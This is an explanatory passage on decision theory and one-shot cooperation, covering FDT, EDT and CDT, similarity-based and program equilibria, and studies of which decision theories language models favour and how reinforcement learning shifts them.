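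The drawback of this remedy is that a caring Rose cooperates with everybody, including people who always defect, and she gets 0 caps against them. FDT avoids this because a selfish Rose who follows it cooperates with her copy but defects against anyone whose choice doesn't depend on hers. A caring Rose is also, strictly speaking, no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. However, evolution and upbringing have produced many caring agents, and nobody has yet built an agent from a full specification of FDT.

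### An undefined step

FDT has no full specification because it relies on a question that nobody knows how to answer in general. Suppose Rose's procedure outputs "defect" in this situation. To evaluate cooperation, she must ask what would happen if the procedure output "cooperate" instead. But a fixed procedure's output for a fixed input is a mathematical fact, so she is asking what would happen if a mathematical falsehood were true. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, and decision theorists often call it a logical counterfactual.

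Schwarz illustrates the difficulty with proof by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime number, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same method would let Rose conclude both that Bill would cooperate and that he would defect if her procedure output "cooperate". FDT needs a rule that changes Bill's action along with hers and leaves most other facts alone. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't have one. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also concede that a full version of FDT requires accounts of logical counterfactuals and of similarity. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, treats the missing account as a separate problem from the theory's counterintuitive advice, since solving one would not solve the other.

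The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks that without such an account, FDT is more a "promissory note" than a theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he points out that a predictor can do better than chance without running anything like the player's procedure, for instance by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. On a natural reading of FDT, this is mere correlation, so the player should take both boxes. But many intermediate cases lie between a crude statistical cue and a full simulation, and at some point between them a tiny change in how the predictor works would have to reverse FDT's advice.

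He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might display a minus sign wherever an ordinary one displays none, and vice versa. The two calculators compute the same thing if people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different things if the sign has its usual meaning. The machinery is the same on either reading, so examining it can't show which is right. This matters less for Rose and Bill if they are exact copies, since any reasonable interpretation of one will fit the other, but it matters a great deal if Bill is a different person who reaches decisions in a roughly similar way.

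MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case called Bomb. A player must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in the left box after predicting that the player would choose the right one, and left a note saying so. MacAskill argues that under FDT the player should take the left box even though it will kill her, because if her procedure output "left", the predictor would have foreseen it and there would be no bomb.

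The decision theorist Abram Demski replied that this is the right policy when judged before the prediction is made. A person who would always take the left box saves $100 almost every time and burns only if the predictor makes a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. Demski added that FDT was meant partly as an umbrella term, and that the precise standard in a related view, updateless decision theory, is to choose the policy with the highest expected value according to the beliefs one held before seeing any evidence. But he acknowledged that this standard covers only single-player games and does not handle uncertainty about logic or games with several players. A Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy can perhaps be treated as one player acting twice, but one against an opponent who is only similar can't, so the reply leaves the original gap open for most Prisoner's Dilemmas.

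### Where the theories part ways

MacAskill suggests that CDT can explain most of the appeal of cooperation if people use it to evaluate character as well as acts. On this view, the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, but it may still be right to be a cooperative person if the game will be repeated, past behaviour affects who is willing to deal with a player, or others can tell what sort of person the player is. Causal theorists can therefore readily recommend repetition and reputation as ways to support cooperation.

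Commitment also narrows the disagreement. Suppose Rose can bind herself to cooperate before someone copies her, and the copy will inherit the commitment. Binding herself causes the copy to cooperate, so she should do it even under CDT. If the offer comes after the copying, with the same acts and payoffs, binding herself has no effect on the copy, so under CDT she should refuse.

The theories therefore disagree only when Rose's choice is correlated with Bill's and she has no way to influence him through later rounds, a visible record or an earlier commitment:

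| Rose's situation in the one-shot cap game | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill chooses independently | defect | defect | defect |
| Rose can commit before Bill is copied from her | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Bill is already an exact copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Bill matches her 90% of the time because of a hidden gene | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Bill has handed over his cap because he reliably predicted that she would respond in kind | defect | defect | cooperate |

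For the hidden-gene situation, the table uses the usual version of EDT, without the tickle defence. In the last situation, Rose can already see Bill's cap, so her choice gives her no new evidence about whether he handed it over. Under EDT she should therefore keep both caps and get 3. But if Bill predicts well, he would rarely hand his cap to someone who reasons this way, so followers of EDT would usually get 1 and followers of FDT would usually get 2. If a contract were available, it would solve this problem for them whichever theory they followed.

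The table does not show that a powerful AI using FDT would share the world's resources with humans, although cooperation in the twin dilemma might suggest this and some readers have drawn that conclusion. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), by Nate Soares, who helped develop FDT, argues that such an agent cooperates only where that gets it more of what it wants. The agent has no reason to cooperate with someone who would cooperate regardless, or with someone who can't tell whether the agent will keep its side of the bargain. Humans are not copies of such an AI and probably could not read its reasoning well enough to make their own choice depend on it.

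### Do people reason this way?

Hofstadter tested his argument on 20 friends and colleagues whom he expected to understand it. Each made a single choice that counted against all 19 others, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

In an experiment reported in *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had eighty students play one-shot games, including several Prisoner's Dilemmas, against changing opponents. Sometimes the students learned the opponent's choice before making their own. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

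Selfish players who follow the dominance argument would defect in all three conditions. Generosity or a wish to repay kindness doesn't explain the result either, because it should produce the most cooperation when the opponent is known to have cooperated. EDT would predict roughly this pattern for players who think others are like them. While the opponent's choice is unknown, a player's own choice seems to be evidence about it. Once the opponent's choice is known, the player's own choice no longer provides evidence about it, and defecting gives the higher payoff.

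Shafir and Tversky suggested that people sometimes act as if they could influence an outcome even though they don't really believe they can, which they called quasi-magical thinking. They also thought that uncertain people often fail to work through what they would do in each case. Either habit could produce the same numbers without any theory of rational choice, and Shafir and Tversky didn't conclude that the students were evidential decision theorists. Even in the uncertain condition, most choices were defections.

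### What language models prefer

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems for testing language models. According to the research group Epoch AI, the set, now called DTBench, has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in some situation, and 130 about what the model itself would favour. Random guessing gets 40% of the first kind right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was getting 98% of them right by August 2026.

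In the original study, models that understood the theories better also agreed more often with EDT than with CDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in the company's recent models. Agreement with EDT also rose when a model used more computation to answer.

EDT may be the wrong label for this preference, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose that answer 10 times. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026), a smaller test of leading models, likewise found that they take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the lesion problem,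 the combination that FDT was designed to produce.

It is hard to say how much of this is independent judgement. In one transcript that Anthropic published, Mythos 5 considers whether to pay off a blackmailer. It recognises the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalls that they favour refusing, and gives that as the expected answer. Models have been trained on many arguments for FDT, and the better ones may just remember them better. A model's stated preference also doesn't settle how it will play. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found both superrational and causal reasoning in the written working of models facing opponents described as similar to them.

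Training can also change these preferences. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2.6 played Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself, with the cap game's payoffs reduced by 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each by its average payoff against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Each answer was in effect playing against 15 choices that were already fixed, which is how a causal decision theorist compares options. Defectors therefore scored higher whenever a group contained both choices, and the model learned to defect.

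The change carried over to abstract questions. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi said yes in none of 20 trials before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. The researchers chose an artificial setting in which the effect would be easy to produce, and they caution that the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier in more general training with several agents. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be when training released models.

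## What follows when players are similar but not identical?

Rose can decide whether to cooperate with Bill by estimating how closely his choice tracks hers. Bill is making the same estimate about her, so what each should do depends on what the other does. Game theorists deal with this circularity by looking for stable combinations of strategies. But the test for a Nash equilibrium treats the players' choices as unconnected, and mutual cooperation in the cap game is never one. Several researchers have therefore proposed other tests.

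### Dependency and Kantian equilibrium

In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), Wolfgang Spohn tries to show that cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can be rational. He assigns a probability to each of the four outcomes, instead of giving each player a separate strategy. If the players are Rose and Bill, these probabilities determine how likely Bill is to cooperate if Rose cooperates, and how likely he is to cooperate if she defects. The probabilities form a dependency equilibrium if, given these conditional probabilities, every action a player might take has an expected payoff at least as high as the alternative's.

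If both players are certain to cooperate, the probabilities don't settle what Bill would do if Rose defected. Spohn fills this gap by using nearby probabilities that give every outcome at least a tiny chance. If the rare defections nearly always coincide, defecting is worth about 1 to Rose and cooperating about 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because the choices can be independent. There are many equilibria in between. In one, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each have probability 3/8, and the two outcomes where only one player cooperates each have probability 1/8. The players' choices then match 3/4 of the time, and each player expects 1.5 from either action.

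Spohn (2003) points out in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* that mutual cooperation is the best of these equilibria for both players. But the definition doesn't single it out. Rose also can't derive a threshold from the correlation, because it is part of the equilibrium rather than a fact about the players that she could look up.

It is also unclear why the choices should be correlated if neither causes the other. According to Meulemans and colleagues, Spohn answers this with a theory of choice that allows causal links between the processes by which the players decide. He was not an obvious supporter of evidential decision theory (EDT), having defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1978. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus with the same main title, keeps the assumption that neither choice causes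 the other and drops only the assumption that the choices are statistically independent.

The economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, from 2010, uses a simpler test. An outcome passes if no player would prefer everyone to change strategy in the same way. If both players in the cap game cooperate with probability *x*, each gets 1 + *x* on average, so both want *x* to be as high as possible, and mutual cooperation is the only symmetric outcome that passes. This is close to Hofstadter's superrationality. Rose only has to ask what would happen if Bill changed with her, not believe that he will. That makes the test easy to apply, but it ignores how alike the players are. If Rose used it to choose her action against someone who always defects, she would cooperate and get 0.

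### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues connect the Nash and Kantian tests with a similarity score, *b*, between 0 and 1. Their definition applies to symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. Suppose everyone follows some strategy *s*, and Rose considers switching to another strategy, *s*′. She assumes that Bill will make the same switch with probability *b* and will otherwise carry on with *s*. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from playing *x* against *y*, then *s* is a *b*-similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative *s*′,

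*u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *b* × *u*(*s*′, *s*′) + (1 − *b*) × *u*(*s*′, *s*).

When *b* is 0, Rose expects to switch alone, and the condition is the one for a Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, she expects Bill to switch with her, and the condition is the Kantian one.

Suppose both players in the cap game are defecting and getting 1 each. If Rose switches to cooperating, she gets 2 if Bill joins her and 0 if he doesn't, an average of 2*b*. This is more than 1 when *b* is above 1/2, so mutual defection is then unstable. Now suppose both are cooperating and getting 2 each. If Rose switches to defecting, she gets 1 if Bill joins her and 3 if he doesn't, an average of 3 − 2*b*. This is more than 2 when *b* is below 1/2, so mutual cooperation is then unstable. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium below 1/2, and mutual cooperation is the only one above it. At exactly 1/2, Rose is indifferent,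 and any strategy that both players share is an equilibrium.

The threshold falls as cooperation becomes more valuable. If cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by *g*, the threshold is 1/*g*. Kundu and colleagues calculate thresholds of 1/5 and 1/10 for games where *g* is 5 and 10.

Grim trigger in the repeated cap game has the same threshold of 1/2. If Rose defects against it, she gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Her average payoff, weighting each round by the chance of reaching it, is 3 − 2δ, the same expression with δ in place of *b*. The chance that Bill switches with her therefore discourages defection in the same way as the chance that he gets to punish her.

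However, similarity above the threshold rules out mutual defection as an equilibrium, while repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts do not. This apparent advantage of the formal model depends on assuming that Rose treats her own possible switch as evidence about Bill's. A causal decision theorist would still defect at any value of *b*. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge this, and offer the equilibrium mainly as a description of how language models reason about similarity, not as a proof that they should reason this way.

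### Why the threshold is not 3/4

The simple EDT calculation for the same payoffs gave a threshold of 3/4. The two calculations differ in what Bill does when he doesn't do the same as Rose. In the simple calculation, he does the opposite, so he cooperates if she defects. In a similarity equilibrium, he sticks to what he was already doing. The table shows what Rose expects in each case if Bill is "60% similar" to her:

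| If Bill doesn't follow Rose, he | Rose cooperates | Rose defects | Threshold for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| does the opposite of what she does | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3/4 |
| keeps defecting | 1.2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| keeps cooperating | 2 | 1.8 | 1/2 |

At both thresholds, Bill is 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects. With a match rate of 3/4, he cooperates 75% of the time if she cooperates and 25% if she defects. With a *b* of 1/2 and a habit of defecting, he cooperates 50% of the time if she cooperates and never if she defects.

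Rose therefore can't make much use of a similarity score until she knows what it measures. If the score is 60%, she should cooperate on one reading and defect on the other. The language models that Kundu and colleagues tested usually assumed that a partner who didn't match them would defect, but a few assumed it would choose the opposite of their own move.

### Larger groups and missing equilibria

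If players are very similar, an equilibrium can't be much worse for them than the best strategy they could all share. Kundu and colleagues prove that in any *b*-similarity equilibrium of a game with *n* players, each player gets at least the payoff from that best shared strategy, minus

*R* × (1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹),

where *R* is the difference between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. The proof considers a player who switches to the best shared strategy. With probability *b*ⁿ⁻¹, everyone else switches too and the player gets the full benefit. Otherwise, the player falls short of it by at most *R*.

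In the cap game, *R* is 3, so a *b* of 0.9 guarantees each player at least 1.7. They get 2, since 0.9 is above the threshold. The guarantee weakens quickly in larger groups. With ten players and the same *b*, the chance that all nine others join a switch is 39%, so the possible shortfall is 61% of *R*.

One unusual member can also undo cooperation in a group. In one game that Kundu and colleagues analyse, each player can contribute one unit to a common pot, which grows by half before the players share it equally. With three players, full contribution is an equilibrium only if each player's similarity scores with the other two add up to at least 1. If two players are exact copies and the third resembles neither, the third does better by keeping its unit.

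Sometimes there is no equilibrium. Suppose two sellers each choose a whole-number price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Let *b* be the probability that when one seller changes price, the other makes the same change. If *b* is below 1/2, either seller expects to gain by undercutting any shared price above 2. If *b* is above 2/5, either seller expects to gain by raising a shared price of 2 to 5, which earns 5 with probability *b* and 0 otherwise. When *b* is between 2/5 and 1/2, no shared price is stable, and choosing prices at random doesn't produce an equilibrium either.

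In a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 2, a loss −2 and a tie 1, the similarity test has no solution for any *b* strictly between 0 and 1. If both players choose rock, each gets 1, and Rose expects more from paper, which gets her 2 if Bill stays with rock and 1 if he switches with her. If both choose at random, wins and losses cancel out, and she expects more from settling on one action, since Bill may settle on the same one and tie with her. A Nash equilibrium, by contrast, exists in every game with finitely many players and actions, as long as players can choose at random. The similarity test therefore can't fully replace the Nash test, although Kundu and colleagues show that it always has a solution in symmetric games with two players and two actions.

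### Choosing a policy instead of an action

A similarity equilibrium gives Rose a reason to cooperate only if she accepts evidential reasoning. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues avoid this requirement by having Rose and Bill each submit a policy to play for them, instead of choosing actions directly. Each policy receives a single number measuring how different the two policies are, and then picks an action. This requires much less transparency than giving each policy the other's code.

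Suppose each policy has a cut-off and cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that. The number is the gap between the two cut-offs plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both cut-offs are 1, both policies always cooperate. If Rose lowers hers to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. Her policy then cooperates only when the noise is 0.8 or less, which happens 80% of the time, while Bill's cooperates 90% of the time. In the cap game, Rose gains 0.2 by cooperating 20 percentage points less, but loses 0.2 because Bill cooperates 10 points less. She is no better off, so the original pair of policies is barely an equilibrium. If each act of cooperation were worth 3 to the other player instead of 2, she would lose 0.1 overall.

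Rose's choice of policy causally affects the number that Bill's policy receives. She can therefore use ordinary Nash reasoning, and the dispute between the decision theories no longer matters. This works for the same reason that a causal decision theorist would commit to cooperating before someone copied her. But Nash reasoning also brings back mutual defection as an equilibrium. If Bill's cut-off is below 0, his policy never cooperates, and Rose can do no better than defect too.

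Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games. For any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold them to, some measure of difference makes it an equilibrium outcome. The measure can be as crude as 0 when both players submit the policies intended for that outcome and 1 otherwise. With a contrived measure, Rose could always cooperate while Bill cooperates two-thirds of the time, which would give her about 1.33 and him about 2.33.

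A more natural measure rules this out. Their second theorem covers symmetric games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does, as in the cap game. It requires the measure to treat the players alike and to give its lowest readings to exact copies. High readings must also carry no information except that the policies differ. Both players then get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on, essentially because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy. This is an advantage over repeated games, which have no such protection against unequal agreements.

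Finding these equilibria was harder than proving that they exist. Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation gave each player a payoff of −1 and full defection −5. When the networks started from random settings and took turns learning to respond to each other, none of 26 runs produced cooperation. The researchers then added an earlier training stage, in which each network learned to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. With this stage added, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little over half of the possible gain. The networks had cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then unlearned some of it while training against each other. These experiments show that learners can stay near a partly cooperative equilibrium once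 training has brought them close to it.

### Inferring similarity from behaviour

Rose could work out how alike she and Bill are from what they both do, instead of relying on a score from somebody else. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that reason this way, which they call embedded Bayesian agents. An ordinary Bayesian agent updates its beliefs about its surroundings when it observes something new. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, and it also updates them on its own actions. If it thinks its partner may be a copy, then learning that it is about to cooperate makes it expect the partner to cooperate too. Neither action causes the other, so the link exists only in the agent's beliefs.

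In one of their examples, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as in the cap game. They care only about the current round, so the threat of later punishment can't influence them. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each gives that possibility a starting probability α, and otherwise thinks that its partner's policy is an independent draw from a large pool. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the partner is a copy has risen to

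α / (α + (1 − α) × *m*),

where *m* is the probability that a policy from the pool would have defected in all *k* rounds. The agents switch to cooperation, and stay with it, once this is above 1/2, which is the similarity threshold for the cap game.

Suppose α is 30%, half of the policies in the pool would defect in the first round, and a quarter would defect in both of the first two. The agents begin by defecting. The probability of facing a copy rises from 30% to 46% after one round and 63% after two, so they cooperate from the third round on. If α is too low, they never switch. For example, if 10% of the pool would defect forever against a defector, the agents switch only if α is above 1/11. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α on grounds of simplicity, because describing a universe with two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing one with two different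 agents of similar complexity. This is a reasonable way to choose a starting belief, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular partner is a copy.

A program that always defects would produce the same early evidence as a copy. Rose would eventually cooperate with it and get 0. She would then know it wasn't a copy, because it had acted differently from her after the same history, and her mistake would affect only one round. But the correction would come too late if the game ended there or the stakes suddenly rose.

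Observed cooperation doesn't show that agents are reasoning about similarity, either. In a broader setting, Meulemans and colleagues construct ordinary Bayesian agents that wrongly believe their own action causes their partner to copy it. These agents also end up cooperating if they start out confident enough in that belief, and they see nothing that contradicts it as long as they keep cooperating.

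The approach seems relevant to real AI systems. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents built on large general-purpose models consistently came to cooperate in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents inferred how similar they were from the full history of their play together, or from how each had played against the same scripted opponents.

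### Who measures similarity, and who can fake it?

If Rose relies on a score, she needs to know that it is genuine. Suppose a score puts *b* at 0.9, but a share *f* of partners with that score are impostors who always defect. Her cooperation then raises the chance that her partner cooperates by only 0.9 × (1 − *f*). In the cap game, she should keep cooperating as long as this increase is at least 1/2, so she can tolerate up to 44% impostors.

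It would be hard to keep impostors that rare if faking didn't lower their payoff. An impostor gets 3 against a cooperator and 1 against another impostor, while an honest player would get 2 and 0. Since impostors always get 1 more, selection would make them more common until cooperating based on the score was no longer worthwhile. To prevent this, faking has to lower an impostor's payoff by more than 1, or the measurement has to catch most of the fakes.

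Oesterheld and colleagues assume that players already have a similarity score, which depends on the policies they actually submit. They suggest that a mediator might supply the score, or that agents might see that the same code base produced them both. Kundu and colleagues calculate scores from how often two models agree on standard test questions. This is easier in practice, but two models could agree on nearly every question and still act differently in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Kundu and colleagues warn that a score unrelated to the partner's strategic behaviour may act as "merely a persuasive label", and that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate AI agents.

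If Rose and Bill need a trusted third party to measure their similarity, they might prefer to use that party as a mediator or have it enforce a contract. Measuring similarity requires less authority, though, so it could be useful where the players would let a third party inspect them but not act for them or fine them.

### "Cooperate with those like me"

People and animals can favour others who resemble them without calculating anything. A policy with a cut-off is a version of this rule, so the formal work partly explains when the rule succeeds. It also shows how strict the cut-off should be. Rose should require a *b* of at least 1/2 in the cap game, but only 1/10 if her cooperation is worth ten times what she gives up.

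More importantly, it shows that likeness matters when it is evidence of how the other player will choose. Kundu and colleagues cite a study in which people were more helpful to strangers who supposedly shared their birthday. A shared birthday is not such evidence, because a defector is as likely to have it as anyone else. The biologist Richard Dawkins described a similar weakness in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), using an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one. Individuals with the beard but not the helpfulness would receive help without giving any.

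The policies in the difference game avoid this weakness because a player can't become less cooperative without also becoming less similar. In the cap game, each reduction in Rose's cooperation has to reduce Bill's by at least half as much. A player's birthday or beard doesn't change when the player defects, so similarity based on either can't meet this condition. A score based on general test questions would meet it only if a change in how Rose plays this game also changed her answers.

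## What changes when each player submits a program the other can read?

A similarity score supports cooperation only if a player can't become less cooperative without changing the score. Players could ensure this by showing each other their whole decision rules, because changing how a rule plays requires changing its text. People can't do this when they choose for themselves, but they can when programs choose for them. In a program game, Rose and Bill each submit a program that reads the other program's source code and then acts for its owner. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

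Suppose the options include CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, DefectBot, which always defects, and CooperateBot, which always cooperates. In the cap game, the payoffs are:

| | Bill submits CliqueBot | Bill submits CooperateBot | Bill submits DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rose submits CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Rose submits CooperateBot** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
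| **Rose submits DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If Rose submits any other program, including one outside the table, Bill's CliqueBot defects, and she gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Two CliqueBots are therefore in equilibrium. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, because nothing Rose submits can make DefectBot cooperate.

Researchers discovered this result several times. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the same payoffs as the cap game and took the set-up from Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. Howard imagined a tournament in which five CliqueBots and five DefectBots all play each other once. Each DefectBot earns 9, while each CliqueBot earns 13 because it gets 2 from each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 from each DefectBot.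 Just before the paper went to print, Howard learned that R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits Ariel Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) and Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) with turning the idea into a general theory of program games.

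### How a program recognises its copy

CliqueBot compares the other program's text with its own. It can't do this by storing a full copy of its own text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard solves this by writing the instructions once and then repeating them in quotation marks. The program checks that the other text begins with the quoted words and then repeats them in quotation marks, so one quoted passage is enough to check both halves. Howard printed a working 37-line BASIC program that does this.

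Programs in Tennenholtz's language don't need this trick, because they can refer directly to their own file and to the other player's. The underlying idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who pointed out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

A more sophisticated program might try to predict what its opponent will do. If both programs do this, neither may ever finish. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by allowing only programs without loops, which always stop. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) allows more general programs and reduces the players' payoffs as computation time increases.

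### A folk theorem for a single meeting

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games. If players choose their strategies independently, possibly at random, and each expects at least the payoff that the others could hold them to, then some program equilibrium gives them exactly those expected payoffs. The theorem applies to any game with finitely many players and actions.

The proof resembles the one for repeated games, except that programs respond to each other's texts instead of to past play. The players all submit the same text, which lists what each should do and how the rest should punish anyone who departs from the agreement. Each program compares the others' texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its owner's part. If one player's text differs, the other programs choose the actions that hold that player's payoff as low as possible. The agreement gives every player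 at least this minimum, so no one gains by submitting a different text.

The theorem covers unequal agreements too. Suppose Rose and Bill submit the same program, which defects if the other player's program is different. If the programs match, it always cooperates when playing for Bill and cooperates with probability 60% when playing for Rose. Rose then expects 2.4 and Bill expects 1.2. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program defects and he gets at most 1, so he does better by submitting the shared program. These payoffs match the averages in the repeated game where Rose defects in two rounds out of five, but here the players get them in one meeting and don't need to expect another.

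In the cap game, independent choices can produce every average payoff that the players could get by coordinating, because each act of cooperation changes the payoffs by the same amounts whatever the other player does. This isn't true of every game. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which each player either fights or gives way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. A fair coin that decided who fights would give each player 5 on average. If they instead choose independently and fight with the same probability, the most each can average is 3.125, when that probability is 5/8.

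Kalai and colleagues close this gap with what they call jointly controlled lotteries. In a simple version, each player randomly picks a program labelled "heads" or one labelled "tails". The programs read each other's labels. Rose's program fights if the labels match, and Bill's fights if they differ. Neither player can shift the odds alone, because the other's random choice keeps them at 50%. Either program also fights if it meets one that isn't on the agreed list, which limits the deviator's payoff to 2.

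### Fragile wording and too many agreements

CliqueBot's dependence on exact wording is a serious weakness. Howard points out that someone could add a few spaces to the program, change the text it checks for to match, and produce a second kind of CliqueBot that defects on the first. In a tournament of ten identical CliqueBots, each earns 18. If five of them have an extra space, each earns 13. If all ten differ from one another, each earns 9, the same as in a tournament of ten DefectBots.

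Two programmers with the same plan could easily write it as different program texts. In Daniel Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld imagines one player writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writing "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Both players intend to cooperate with a copy, but their programs defect on each other because the texts differ.

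Howard suggests comparing only the part of each program that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs could then cooperate even if they differed elsewhere, but those parts would still have to match exactly. A programmer could also give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues object that someone must then decide in advance which programs belong on the list, so the program can't work out for itself whether a newcomer is worth cooperating with. They instead propose FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

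The other drawback is the number of equilibria. The folk theorem provides an equilibrium for equal sharing, one in which Rose expects 2.4 and Bill 1.2, another with their shares reversed, and many more, but it gives the players no way to choose among them. The method relies on matching texts, so if Rose submits the text that favours her and Bill submits the one that favours him, the programs find a difference and both defect. Each player then gets 1, although both would have expected more if they had agreed on either text.

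### Gauthier and Binmore on visible dispositions

The philosopher David Gauthier makes a similar argument about people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He distinguishes straightforward maximisers, who always defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, from constrained maximisers, who cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. If people can see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximisers get 2 each, and every other pair gets 1 each. Gauthier concludes that a rational person would become a constrained maximiser and let others see it.

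Binmore suggested the set-up that Howard used, but he rejects this argument and calls it the fallacy of the transparent disposition. He doubts that people can bind themselves in advance to play a certain way, and he doubts that others can read them well enough to know that they have. If people could do both, he would say they were playing a different game from the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

Program games turn both of Gauthier's assumptions into rules. Players are bound by the programs they submit because they can't step in after the programs have read each other, and the code each program reads is the code that runs. Under these rules, CliqueBot does what Gauthier wanted constrained maximisers to do, and ordinary equilibrium reasoning is enough to support it. Binmore is right that this is a different game. Whether people's dispositions are as fixed and as visible as submitted code is the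 remaining question, and it is mostly one of fact.

*Observable Strategies* (Wärneryd, 2009) also uses Gauthier's two dispositions to illustrate a logical problem. If people can respond to these dispositions, at least two more are possible, one that cooperates with both types and one that cooperates only with straightforward maximisers. Every disposition then needs a response to the two new ones, so the list keeps growing. Two dispositions allow four patterns of response, four allow 16, and 16 allow 65,536.

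No list of dispositions can be complete. For any proposed list, there is a disposition that responds to each entry by doing the opposite of what that entry does when it meets itself. This disposition differs from each entry in how it responds to that entry, so it is not on the list. Therefore, no game can let players see each other's strategies perfectly and also respond in every conceivable way.

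Program games avoid the contradiction by restricting the possible responses. A program is a finite text in an agreed language, and no program can carry out many of the conceivable patterns of response. This restriction doesn't affect CliqueBot, which treats all texts other than its own the same way, but it does matter for stronger claims. For example, if Gauthier's two dispositions are the only ones allowed, constrained maximisers never do worse than straightforward ones. That is no longer true once some people cooperate only with straightforward maximisers, who get 3 from these people while constrained maximisers get 1.

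### Is this a new theory of rational choice?

Howard thought the program game made Rapoport's argument for cooperating with a similar player "completely clear". Barasz and colleagues likewise see their results as supporting some of the intuitions behind superrationality. But Rose doesn't need a new decision theory to submit CliqueBot. Bill's program reads hers, so her choice of program has a causal effect on what his program does.

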